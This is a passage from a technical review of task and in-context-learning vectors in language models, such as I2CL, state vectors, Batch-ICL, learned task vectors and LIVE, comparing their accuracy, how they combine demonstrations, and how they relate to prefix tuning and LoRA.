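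Results on other tasks are also mixed. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (Woo, Shin and Hwang, 2026) tested I2CL on 12 classification benchmarks, several of which require common sense or factual knowledge. With Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, I2CL averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 73.5% zero-shot and 78.6% few-shot. It raised accuracy on classifying news topics from 58.8% to 83.3%. On judging whether factual claims are true, it lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 72.8%, while demonstrations raised it to 86.0%. With Gemma 2 27B, I2CL recovered only half a point of the 5.7-point gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy.

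In contrast, Park and colleagues found that I2CL outperformed ten-shot prompting on the 57 simple tasks from the function-vector repository, scoring 79.9% against 76.8% with Llama 3.1 8B. But I2CL scored only 27.1% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, where ten-shot prompting scored 36.5%. It also trailed by 16 points on ANLI, which asks whether one text follows from another. A fixed context vector with 128 coefficients appears to be enough for naming topics or converting words, but not for tasks where the model has to reason about each query.

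### Why copies of one vector interfere

I2CL gives each layer a vector recorded at that layer. When Yang and colleagues inserted the same function vector at every fourth layer, accuracy collapsed. Vectors they trained separately for those layers reached 82.4% accuracy, so inserting vectors at several layers was not itself the problem.

Because the residual stream is a running sum, whatever the experimenter adds at one layer is still there at the next. Suppose that an experimenter adds a vector $v$ after layer 4 and again after layer 8. Let $R(v)$ be the change that layers 5 to 8 make in response to the first addition. The total change to the hidden state after layer 8 is then

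$$\underbrace{v + R(v)}_{\text{from the first injection}} + \underbrace{v}_{\text{from the second}} = 2v + R(v)$$

Unless later layers cancel the vector, eight copies add up to a push eight times as large as intended, plus the layers' responses to those copies. The copies may also be redundant, because if layers 5 to 8 have already used $v$ to move the hidden state towards the right answer, the second copy would only start the same work again.

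Replacing the hidden state at several layers avoids this build-up, because each replacement erases what came before. But Yang and colleagues found that this also reduced accuracy, from 37.8% to 19.2%. This is probably because the last replacement is near the output. By then, a state recorded on the dummy query "Chile →" may already contain "Santiago", and few layers remain to change it to "Lima".

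I2CL's ablations include a related failure. When Li and colleagues stored whole hidden states instead of each layer's outputs, accuracy was 56.8%, slightly below zero-shot. They suggest that calibration was harder because hidden states accumulate outputs across layers. The hidden state after layer 3 contains the outputs of layers 1, 2 and 3, so adding stored states at all 32 layers inserts layer 1's output 32 times and layer 32's output once. Storing each layer's outputs separately inserts them only once.

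### What scaling can fix

The simplest way to correct for injecting eight copies would be to make each one an eighth as strong. The total would then reach the right strength at the last injection, but the early layers would receive too weak a vector.

Hidden states also differ in length from layer to layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that one fixed strength can therefore be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. It sets the strength as a fraction $\alpha$ of the current state's length, where $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1:

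$$\tilde h = h + \alpha \lVert h\rVert\, \hat v$$

This makes $\alpha$ mean the same thing at every layer, but the additions still accumulate. If the layers in between change nothing, eight additions of 10% in the same direction add up to more than 80% of the state's original length. Restoring the length after each addition, as the ICV does, keeps the state from growing, but the added direction still makes up an increasing share of it.

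I2CL can compensate because it fits all its coefficients together, with every injection active. If layer 20 already responds strongly to injections at earlier layers, calibration can lower layer 20's $\beta$ or make its $\lambda$ negative. The default coefficients are not adjusted this way, which may be part of why they have so little effect.

Injections can also be added one layer at a time. *TopoSteer* (2026) questions the usual practice of choosing several layers from a single run of the unmodified model, since the layer scores may no longer hold after the first injection. Its sequential version injects at one layer, runs the model again, and recomputes the vectors and layer scores before choosing the next layer. This takes one extraction run per layer instead of one in total. Woo and colleagues' method similarly fits a correction to each layer in order and keeps the earlier corrections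 on, so each new one has to supply only the part of the demonstrations' effect that is still missing.

Injections may even support one another when each suits its layer. *CircuitSteer* (2026) argues that a model's later layers tend to undo a single injection, and that vectors aligned with the features active at each layer can prevent this. That would fit Brumley and colleagues' finding that the ICV works less well when it is injected at fewer layers.

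Injecting at more layers still does not always work better. *First-Order Steering* (2026) computed separate vectors for all layers at once and found that this improved control in some models but not others. *CoT Vectors* (2025) extracted vectors that carry the effect of step-by-step reasoning and tested them on school mathematics problems with a Qwen model. Injecting at layers 3, 7 and 15 together worked better than injecting at any one layer, but the benefit depended on the combination of layers.

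## How should the contributions of several demonstrations be combined?

I2CL weights every demonstration equally in its average. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the model processes the demonstrations together and can rely on some more than others. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what each demonstration contributes to the function vector.

### Do the contributions add up?

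Wang and colleagues compute a function vector for each prompt, instead of averaging over many prompts as Todd and colleagues do. They then run the prompt again with most of the last token's attention blocked, so that it can read only example $i$ and the query. This gives a separate vector $v_i$ for each example. Finally, they look for weights $w_i$ that rebuild the full vector from the separate ones:

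$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

They fit the weights by least squares, which minimises the total squared error. They use one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts, so $w_1$ applies to whichever example comes first. With five-shot prompts, the fit adjusts only five numbers, however many prompts there are.

The fit was close. In the model Gemma 2 2B, the mean cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original vectors was at least 0.925, where 1 means they point the same way. The mean $R^2$, the share of variation the fit explains, was at least 0.875.

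Attention is partly additive because a head's output is a weighted average over the tokens it attends to. If a head gives little weight to the query, its output on the full prompt should be close to a weighted average of its outputs on the separate examples. It is less obvious that the same few weights would work for all heads and for every prompt in the batch.

The vectors from different examples are also not entirely independent. In an ordinary run, the third example's tokens attend to the first two examples, so $v_3$ may partly reflect them. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with attention between the examples blocked, and the fit met the same thresholds. This result is stronger evidence that each example makes its own contribution.

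They also injected the rebuilt vector into zero-shot prompts, because two vectors can be close and still affect the model differently. The rebuilt vector kept most of the original's effect on accuracy when the examples could attend to one another, and a substantial part when they could not. A small check with 20-shot prompts on two tasks gave similar results. All the tasks were simple mappings such as country to capital, so additivity may not hold for tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

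### When one example is ambiguous

Suppose that a prompt for the past tense contains "walk → walked", "sing → sang" and "cut → cut". The last pair fits the past tense, but it also fits the rule "copy the word". Let the first number of each example's vector measure the push towards the past tense and the second the push towards copying. The clear examples might give (1, 0) each and the ambiguous one (0.5, 0.5). With equal weights, the sum is

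$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.5,0.5) \approx (0.83,\ 0.17)$$

With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, it is

$$0.45\,(1,0) + 0.45\,(1,0) + 0.10\,(0.5,0.5) = (0.95,\ 0.05)$$

The past tense outweighs copying by 5 to 1 in the first sum and by 19 to 1 in the second. Injecting the first sum at a higher strength would not raise its ratio, because it would strengthen copying as well.

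Language models do seem to weight examples in this way. Wang and colleagues built prompts with about two ambiguous examples for every clear one. Their ten-shot past-tense prompts had three clear examples, which would receive 30% of the attention to examples if the heads spread it evenly. The clear examples received 61% in the ordinary run, but only 32% when attention between examples was blocked. On this task, the extra weight on clear examples therefore depended almost entirely on attention between examples. On some other tasks, the heads gave clear examples more weight even with that attention blocked.

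The preference works through the examples' keys. Each token has a key, which determines how much attention it receives, and a value, which is the information it passes on. When Wang and colleagues gave the ambiguous examples keys recorded from clear ones, the preference disappeared. Attention again depended mainly on position, with later examples receiving more.

They also tested whether the better weighting improves the function vector. They combined the keys and queries from a run in which the examples could attend to one another with the values from a run in which they could not, and then did the reverse. The first run's keys and queries usually raised the vector's accuracy more than its values did, and its values sometimes lowered the accuracy. Letting the examples attend to one another therefore helps mainly by changing how much weight each example gets.

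Methods that process each demonstration separately can't account for how informative it is relative to the others. I2CL, for example, gives "cut → cut" equal weight in the average, even though it is less informative than the other demonstrations. A vector taken from a whole prompt already includes the model's own weighting of the demonstrations.

Even with better weights, a weighted sum is still a single vector, so it could not represent the mappings that Dong and colleagues found a single vector cannot represent.

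### Borrowing from gradient descent

Several methods take their rule for combining demonstrations from an analogy with training. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_0$. A step of gradient descent on training inputs $x_i$ adds $\sum_i e_i x_i^\top$ to the weights, where $e_i$ is the error signal for example $i$ times the learning rate. Given a new input $q$, the trained layer outputs

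$$W_0\, q + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top q)$$

Attention can take nearly the same form. A real attention head applies a softmax, which turns the raw match between a query and each key into shares that add up to 1. Without the softmax and a scaling factor, the output for a query vector $q$ is

$$W_{\text{ZSL}}\, q + \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q)$$

Here $W_{\text{ZSL}}\,q$ is the output without demonstrations, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are now the key and value of demonstration token $i$. The values take the place of the error signals. If demonstrations act like training updates, techniques that improve training might also improve how the demonstrations' contributions are combined.

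### The state vector

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that developed I2CL, apply this idea to the arrows in the prompt in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*. They record the attention outputs at an arrow in the first $L$ layers and join them into one state vector $\mathcal{V}$. On a new query, they replace the arrow's attention outputs in those layers with the stored ones.

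Without further changes, this is equivalent to the method of Hendel and colleagues. The arrow token starts from the same embedding in both prompts, so if its attention outputs are the same in the first $L$ layers, its hidden state after layer $L$ is the same too.

The first change is to average over several arrows. In a ten-shot prompt, every demonstration has an arrow, and at each one the model has to predict an answer from the demonstrations before it. Li, Liu and colleagues call the average inner optimisation:

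$$\overline{\mathcal{V}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{V}_i$$

The idea of averaging the vectors comes from model soups, in which researchers average the weights of several trained models. The method averages only the last seven vectors because the early arrows have too few demonstrations before them.

The second change treats the difference between neighbouring vectors as a gradient, since one more demonstration separates them:

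$$E_i = \mathcal{V}_i - \mathcal{V}_{i-1}, \qquad \widehat{\mathcal{V}} = \overline{\mathcal{V}} + \text{momentum}(E_2, \dots, E_N)$$

Momentum is a training technique that carries part of each step, in this case half, over into the next. Adding the result pushes the vector further in the direction it was already moving as the model processed more demonstrations.

They tested both changes on 12 tasks, including antonyms, translation and the countries where landmarks are located. They scored only the first token of each answer and used a development set to choose $L$ for each task.

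| Method | Llama 2 7B | Recovered share | GPT-J | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.2% | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Function vector | 44.7% | 54% | 37.4% | 47% |
| Replaced state | 69.4% | 83% | 41.4% | 53% |
| State vector, averaged | 76.0% | 91% | 47.8% | 63% |
| State vector, averaged with momentum | 76.3% | 92% | 49.7% | 66% |
| Ten-shot | 83.1% | 100% | 73.1% | 100% |

Averaging accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the replaced state on Llama 2 7B and about three quarters on GPT-J. There is also a simpler explanation than gradient descent for why averaging helps. Each arrow's vector contains traces of the word just before it, and averaging over seven different words dilutes them. In line with this, Li, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy depended more on the choice of dummy query than on the demonstrations. On the landmark task, averaging raised Llama 2 7B's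 accuracy from 57.8% to 81.0% and cut the standard deviation across random draws from 26.3 points to 1.7.

Injecting the vector helped much less when the demonstrations were still in the prompt. With momentum, it raised accuracy from 83.1% to 83.8% on Llama 2 7B and from 73.1% to 74.4% on GPT-J. Li, Liu and colleagues also merged vectors from groups of demonstrations to handle prompts of up to 100 examples.

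### Batch-ICL

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, average over separate runs instead of over positions in one prompt. For four demonstrations, they run the model on four one-shot prompts, each ending with the real query. They take the last token's output $f_i(x_q)$ at a chosen layer $k$ from each run, and put the average into a zero-shot run at the same layer:

$$\bar f(x_q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x_q)$$

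In the analogy, an ordinary prompt is like training on one example at a time, where each update depends on the earlier ones. Batch-ICL is like computing every update from the same starting point and then averaging them, so the order of the examples cannot affect the result.

The average depends on the query, so an experimenter cannot store it and reuse it as a task vector. The model has to process all the demonstrations again for every query, although several short prompts take less compute than one long one. On a news-topic dataset with four demonstrations, Batch-ICL took 513 seconds and ordinary prompting took 697.

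With four demonstrations, Batch-ICL raised Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on five classification tasks from 45.6% to 54.5%, and Llama 2 13B's from 55.2% to 58.7%. Most of the 7B gain came from recognising paraphrases, where accuracy rose from 40.5% to 66.9%, and judging whether one text follows from another, where it rose from 53.0% to 65.2%. The other three tasks gained about two points on average. In English-to-French translation, Batch-ICL scored slightly below ordinary prompting with both models.

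The ordinary prompts were a weak baseline. With four demonstrations, Llama 2 7B scored 28.7% on news topics, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among the four labels. Li, Liu and colleagues measured 76.0% for the same model on the same dataset with ten demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues also chose $k$ for each task using 300 labelled examples, which ordinary prompting does not need.

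Batch-ICL works about equally well at any layer past a certain depth, whereas replacing a state fails in late layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because Batch-ICL's one-shot runs include the real query. By the late layers, each run has probably partly computed its answer to that query, so averaging there may be much like pooling the answers of four one-shot prompts. Pooling would help even if the process did not resemble training.

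Reading the examples separately also prevents the model from using one example to interpret another. To restore some of this interaction, Zhang and colleagues feed the average back into each one-shot run and average again at the next layer. They compare this to a second pass over the training data. After two rounds, the average covers all $N^2$ ordered pairs of examples. On film-review sentiment with four examples, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 58.8% after one round to 62.1% after four and 67.8% after ten. Llama 2 13B did not improve over the first four rounds. These figures are upper limits because the researchers chose the best layer separately for each test query, which requires knowing the answer.

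### Iterative Vectors

The state vector comes from a single prompt, whereas *Iterative Vectors* (Liu and Deng, 2025) builds vectors from many examples, which the model processes in batches. The method extracts the internal adjustments that the examples cause and refines them with each batch, much as training improves weights step by step. The finished vectors steer the model without the examples that produced them.

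Liu and Deng call the adjustments meta-gradients, but they never run backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients from a model's errors. In tests on four models, the vectors did significantly better than ordinary in-context learning. Liu and Deng say the refinement makes the vectors more stable and effective. Where the batches contain more examples than the prompt, some of the advantage may come from the extra data.

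### How far does the analogy hold?

The formulas for training and attention match exactly only for a single layer of attention without the softmax, and even there the match is only in form. In training, $e_i$ is an error signal that specifies how to change the output to reduce a particular loss. The derivation does not show that a demonstration's value vector plays this role, or which loss it would reduce. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the state vector lacks a rigorous theoretical foundation.

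One of their experiments counts against the analogy. If the differences $E_i$ behaved like gradients, other standard training algorithms should work on them too. On six tasks with Llama 2 7B, the replaced state averaged 52.9% accuracy and the state vector with momentum averaged 65.2%. Replacing momentum with Adagrad, RMSprop or Adam reduced accuracy to 11.7%, 0.8% and 6.7%, respectively.

These algorithms rescale each number in the update by the typical size of its past changes, so numbers that barely changed can move about as far as those that changed a lot. In a state vector, this probably amplifies noise. The differences reflect both the added demonstration and the new word before the arrow, say "Peru" instead of "Japan". Li, Liu and colleagues did not search all the settings, so poorly chosen step sizes may have contributed to the failure.

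Wang and colleagues point to a further mismatch. In the simplest theoretical models of in-context learning, one step of gradient descent gives the prediction

$$\hat y = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top x_{n+1}$$

where $x_{n+1}$ is the query and $\eta$ the learning rate. This formula gives the most weight to examples whose inputs resemble the query. The function-vector heads instead favour examples that make the task clear. Wang and colleagues show that a simple model with softmax attention and a fixed set of possible tasks can produce both the additivity and the preference for clear examples, so neither finding requires the gradient-descent formula.

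## What happens when the vector is trained by gradient descent?

Yang and colleagues use gradient descent to train a learned task vector, whereas the state vector and Iterative Vectors only borrow ideas from it. They freeze the model's weights, add a trainable vector to a hidden state, and adjust that vector to make the correct answers more probable.

### Training on the answers

For a query $x$ with correct answer $y$, training minimises

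$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log P(y \mid x, \theta, \mathbb{L}, \mathbb{P})$$

Here $\mathbb{L}$ is the set of layers and $\mathbb{P}$ the set of token positions that receive the vector $\theta$. In the simplest case, both sets have one member, and the last token's state $h$ after one layer becomes $h + \theta$. If the query is "Peru", the loss is low when the model gives "Lima" a high probability. A vector that only promotes "Lima" would do badly if the next query is "Norway", so training has to find a change that helps across queries. For answers of several tokens, the loss averages over the tokens.

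One vector for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. When Yang and colleagues use more than one layer or position, they train a separate vector for each combination of layer and position, so eight layers and five positions need 40 vectors, or 163,840 numbers.

The optimiser is AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, which keeps the learned values from growing too large. Training lasts at most ten rounds of up to 100 examples. It stops early if validation accuracy does not improve for two rounds in a row, and the experimenters keep the best vector. On one sentiment dataset with Llama 2 7B, training and evaluation together took 58 seconds, compared with 66 for I2CL and 91 for the state vector.

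They tested eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters: six Llama models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Yi 34B. Three of the seven main datasets come from Todd and colleagues, and their tasks are to give a country's capital, a word's antonym or a word's first letter in upper case. The other four are classification datasets: SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), TREC (types of question), and SNLI and RTE (whether one text follows from another).

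### Accuracy at each layer

When the vector was placed at the last token in Llama 3.1 8B, the learned task vector beat both 2023 methods at every layer. At the middle layer, it averaged 83.5%, compared with 37.8% for the replaced state and 37.3% for the function vector. Eight-shot prompting averaged just under 80%, which the learned vector matched or exceeded in the early layers.

Accuracy fell with depth, but the learned vector remained useful in late layers, where the extracted vectors mostly failed. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence against a critical depth beyond which a model can't use a task vector. A vector trained for a late layer can directly raise the probability of the label words, while the query's own state determines which one the model predicts.

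The results at the middle layer of the three largest models were less favourable:

| Model | Zero-shot | Learned task vector | Eight-shot | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.5% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 12.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 86% |
| Yi 34B | 14.8% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 100% |

Llama 3 70B averaged 2.5% zero-shot on the seven tasks. A model that always answered "positive" would average about 7%, because it would get about half of the film reviews right. This means that Llama 3 70B seldom answered with one of the expected words without help. Part of what any vector recovers on these tasks must therefore be the form of the answer. To reach 78%, the model also has to choose correctly among the possible answers, but the recovered share does not show how much of the gain comes from each.

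### Other positions and several layers

Yang and colleagues also varied where the vector goes. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Where the vector goes | Replaced state | Function vector | Learned task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
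| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |
| Last token, layer 16, with an eight-shot prompt | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

Versions of the paper differ on which scores belong to the last five tokens and which to every fourth layer. One version gives the learned vector 86.4% for five tokens and 82.4% for every fourth layer, and swaps the extracted vectors' scores in the same way. The labels in the table are probably correct, because a separate test of layer spacing also gives 86.4% for every fourth layer. If so, copies of the function vector at every fourth layer scored 31.9% rather than 6.1%, which is still worse than a single copy but not a collapse in accuracy.

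A vector at the fourth token can work because attention heads in the remaining layers can carry its effect to the last token. But Qwen 2.5 32B scored 36.0% with the vector at the fourth token and 75.6% with it at the last, so Yang and colleagues' description of learned vectors as effective at arbitrary positions is too strong for this model.

Injecting vectors at more layers did not always help either. When they were injected only at the last token, using every eighth layer gave 88.5%, every fourth 86.4% and every second 82.4%.

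Only the combination of several layers with five positions failed consistently, scoring 45% to 53% across the eight models. Yang and colleagues trace the failure to the capitals, capital-letter and antonym tasks, and suggest that training so many vectors at once tends to cause overfitting on such simple tasks. The drop on those tasks must have been severe, because if the four classification tasks averaged 85%, the other three would have averaged only about 7% to give 51.4% overall.

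The number of vectors cannot fully explain the results. Injecting at every second layer on the last token uses about 16 vectors and scored 82.4%, while injecting at every eighth layer on five tokens uses about 20 and scored 50.5%. Increasing those 20 vectors to about 40, and then to about 80, made almost no difference.

The length of the prompts may matter more. A capitals prompt is little more than the country's name and "Answer:", so the last five tokens can include the name. Injection at layer 16 comes after the model has had half its layers to process the name, whereas injection from layer 0 onwards changes the name's hidden state before that processing happens. Training could have set the vectors close to zero, so this explanation also requires that ten short rounds did not find a good setting. Accuracy on the training examples would help decide between the explanations, since an overfitted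 vector should do well on them.

### Adding the vector to a few-shot prompt

The learned vector can also improve a prompt that already contains demonstrations. Yang and colleagues trained it on eight-shot prompts, drawing the demonstrations from examples they had not used to train the vector. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding the learned vector raised accuracy from just under 80% to 84.6%, while adding either extracted vector lowered accuracy. The learned vector also raised accuracy on the larger models, from 81.9% to 88.4% on Llama 3 70B, from 81.3% to 89.7% on Yi 34B and from 85.4% to 87.1% on Qwen 2.5 32B.

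On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the vector already reached 83.5% without any demonstrations, so the eight demonstrations added only about one point, compared with ten points on Llama 3 70B.

### Choosing the short-term reward

In all seven main tasks, each question has one short correct answer. To test longer answers, Yang and colleagues used the Myopic dataset, where each question offers a smaller reward now or a larger one later, such as one film today or two next week. The vector should make the model prefer the immediate reward. GPT-5 rated each response from 0 to 10, with 10 for choosing the immediate reward and 0 for choosing the later one or giving an irrelevant reply.

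Responses with the learned vector got higher average ratings than responses with either extracted vector or few-shot prompting, and results were similar for the other models. This is evidence that training on answers works when an answer has many tokens. It is weaker evidence about complex generation, because the rating depends almost entirely on which of two options the model picks. The same preference also applies to every question, which should suit a fixed vector.

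### Training the vector to imitate demonstrations

LIVE, the method of Peng and colleagues for questions about images, has a different target. Its vectors should make the model's output without demonstrations resemble its output with 32 of them. Each layer $l$ has its own vector $v_l$ and strength $\alpha_l$, and the model adds $\alpha_l v_l$ to every token's state at that layer. With 32 layers of 4,096 numbers and 32 strengths, this comes to 131,104 trained numbers. The loss is

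$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid D, x)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid x, v, \alpha)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log P(y \mid x, v, \alpha)$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output distribution with the vectors is from the one with demonstrations $D$. The second term is the answer loss that Yang and colleagues use, here weighted by $\lambda = 0.5$.

The two loss terms have different effects on the vector. Suppose the recorded answer to a question about a photograph is "surfboard", and the model with demonstrations gives "surfboard" a probability of 0.6 and "board" 0.3. The answer loss rewards only "surfboard", while the imitation term also keeps "board" likely. The imitation term can therefore preserve reasonable alternatives from the model's predictions, but it would preserve the model's mistakes too.

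For every training question, Peng and colleagues draw a new random set of 32 demonstrations. The quirks of any one set should then largely cancel out. With IDEFICS-9B, the results on the two benchmarks were:

| Method | VQAv2 | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 29.3% | 30.5% |
| Replaced state at the best layer | 43.7% | 32.7% |
| LIVE, answer loss only | 41.6% | 44.0% |
| LIVE, imitation only | 54.8% | 46.9% |
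| LIVE, both | 58.5% | 50.1% |
| 32-shot | 56.2% | 48.5% |

LIVE recovered about 109% of the gap on both benchmarks. Each query took 57 milliseconds, compared with 469 with 32 demonstrations. On a newer model, IDEFICS2 8B, vectors trained with eight demonstrations per question scored 70.3% on VQAv2 and 58.5% on OKVQA, while eight-shot prompting scored 66.2% and 57.7%.

The vectors also reproduce much of what demonstrations do inside the model, although the loss compares only outputs. Peng and colleagues compared how demonstrations and the vectors each shift the hidden state of the first answer token. The cosine similarity between the two shifts was 0.74 on VQAv2 and 0.83 on OKVQA, compared with 0.49 and 0.33 for the replaced state.

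Each layer needed its own vector. When Peng and colleagues trained one vector for all layers to share, accuracy fell to 37.9% on VQAv2 and 41.1% on OKVQA. Interference between repeated copies therefore affects trained vectors as well as extracted ones, even when every copy is in place during training.

### Answers or imitation?

When trained only to imitate the few-shot output, LIVE came within two points of 32-shot prompting on both benchmarks but did not pass it, as one would expect. Adding the correct answers as a training target raised LIVE's performance above that of 32-shot prompting.

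On VQAv2, however, training with the answer loss alone scored 13 points lower than training with imitation alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that a vector with so few trainable numbers captures the task more reliably from the model's few-shot behaviour than from the answers. But Yang and colleagues got good results by training even fewer numbers on answers, so the vector's size is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

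The difference in tasks could explain this. A sentiment label is one of two words, and a few hundred examples are enough to show that. Answers about images are open-ended, so a single recorded answer leaves out other acceptable ones that the few-shot output includes. The injection points may matter too. LIVE injects at every layer and token, and on Llama 3.1 8B the worst result for learned task vectors also came from combining many layers with several tokens. I2CL trains on answers and injects just as widely, but it fits only 128 coefficients to stored activations. No experiment has compared the two training targets with the same model, tasks and injection points, so neither is clearly better in general.

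### How much labelled data does training use?

For each learned task vector, Yang and colleagues set aside as many labelled examples as the test set contains: 97 for capitals, 300 for capital letters, 400 for antonyms and up to 1,000 for a classification task. Some of these are for validation; of the 400 antonyms, 240 are for training and 160 for choosing when to stop. The method that scored 83.5% therefore used hundreds of answers, while the one that scored just under 80% used eight.

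Data alone does not explain the trained vector's advantage over the function vector. Yang and colleagues averaged the function vector over eight-shot prompts, one for each test query, so it also drew on far more than eight demonstrations. It still scored 46 points lower than the trained vector on Llama 3.1 8B.

LIVE uses more data again, with 8,000 labelled question-answer pairs for each benchmark. Peng and colleagues repeated the training with fewer:

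| What the model receives | VQAv2 | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|
| LIVE, 100 training pairs | 29.4% | 30.6% |
| LIVE, 300 | 49.7% | 38.4% |
| LIVE, 700 | 51.0% | 45.8% |
| LIVE, 2,000 | 56.6% | 47.2% |
| LIVE, 8,000 | 58.5% | 50.1% |
| One demonstration in the prompt | 51.4% | 40.8% |
| 32 demonstrations in the prompt | 56.2% | 48.5% |

When trained on 100 pairs, LIVE did no better than zero-shot prompting. On VQAv2, a single demonstration in the prompt did slightly better than vectors trained on 700 pairs. LIVE needed about 2,000 pairs to pass 32-shot prompting on VQAv2, and between 4,000 and 6,000 on OKVQA. Too little training may explain some of the failure with 100 pairs, since the vectors received only about 60 updates if the procedure stayed at ten passes in batches of 16.

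Adding more random demonstrations to the prompt would not have closed the gap with LIVE. Going from 32 to 64 raised few-shot accuracy by 0.5 points on VQAv2 and 0.1 on OKVQA. Peng and colleagues got a larger gain by choosing the demonstrations with two selection methods, RICE and MMICES. With 32 demonstrations, the better of the two reached 58.1% on VQAv2 and 51.1% on OKVQA. That cuts LIVE's lead on VQAv2 to half a point and puts LIVE a point behind on OKVQA, though both methods still need 32 demonstrations in the prompt for every query.

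## How does a trained vector differ from prompt tuning, prefix tuning and LoRA?

Training a few thousand numbers while the rest of the model stays frozen is a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which predates task vectors. Three of the best-known methods are prompt tuning, prefix tuning and LoRA. Their smallest versions train about as many numbers as a learned task vector has, but those numbers enter the computation at different points.

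### Where the trained numbers enter

Prompt tuning works at the input, where the model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put extra vectors before the query's embeddings and trained only those. The model processes these virtual tokens like ordinary ones, though they need not match any real word. With 100 of them, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning of T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on a set of eight language-understanding tasks. T5 XXL did well even with one, but smaller models needed more. One virtual token in T5 XXL has 4,096 numbers, as many as a learned task vector for Llama 3.1 8B.

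*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adds virtual positions and trains their activations at every layer, instead of training only the input and letting the model compute the rest. Attention heads read other positions through their keys and values, so this amounts to training extra keys and values. A prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as GPT-2 did about as well as full fine-tuning at describing tables of data in words.

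LoRA, the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, changes the weights. If a weight matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into $Wx$, LoRA freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. In the smallest case, rank one, these are just two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$Wx \;\rightarrow\; Wx + b\,(a^\top x)$$

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has almost 17 million numbers, while its rank-one update has 8,192.

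### A prefix inside one attention head

Suppose that a head at the last token has the query vector $q$, and that the tokens of the prompt have keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head's output is

$$o = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j e^{q^\top k_j}\, v_j, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{q^\top k_j}$$

A prefix with one position adds a key $k_p$ and a value $v_p$. The sum gains one term, and so does $Z$:

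$$o' = \frac{Z\,o + e^{q^\top k_p}\, v_p}{Z + e^{q^\top k_p}} = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda\, v_p, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{q^\top k_p}}{Z + e^{q^\top k_p}}$$

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derives this form for prefixes of any length. The prefix mixes its value into the output, and $\lambda$ is the share of attention it receives. If $Z$ is 3 and the prefix's term is 1, then $\lambda$ is 1/4. A query that matches the prefix's key better might raise the term to 9, which makes $\lambda$ 3/4 and gives the same value vector three times the weight.

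Peng and colleagues' formula for demonstrations has the same form, because demonstrations also add keys and values for the query to attend to. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) therefore treats in-context learning as a special case of prefix tuning. In this respect, a prefix resembles a few-shot prompt more than a task vector does.

When the prefix has several positions, it contributes a weighted average of their values, so the direction of that average can also depend on the query. However, Petrov and colleagues found that attention was spread over the prefix in nearly the same way whatever the input, so the direction hardly changed.

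A learned task vector skips this weighting and turns the hidden state $h$ into $h + \theta$. The addition is the same for "Peru" and "Norway", and it doesn't shrink what was there before. The three smallest cases compare as follows:

| Method | Change where it applies | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix, one position | $o \rightarrow (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda v_p$ | The query and the other tokens, between 0 and 1 |
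| LoRA, rank one | $Wx \rightarrow Wx + b\,(a^\top x)$ | The input $x$, with no limit and either sign |
| Learned task vector | $h \rightarrow h + \theta$ | Nothing, since the amount is fixed |

The amount is fixed only at the insertion point. Yang and colleagues write out what happens in the attention heads that follow. If the last token gives itself the attention weight $c$, the vector adds

$$c\; W_O W_V\, \theta$$

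to a head's output, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. (This leaves out the normalisation between layers.) The weight $c$ depends on the query, so in later layers the vector acts much like the value of a prefix.

### What a prefix or a vector cannot change

A prefix multiplies a head's attention weight on every other token by the same factor, $1-\lambda$. If a head gives "Peru" twice as much attention as "capital", no prefix added in that layer can change that ratio.

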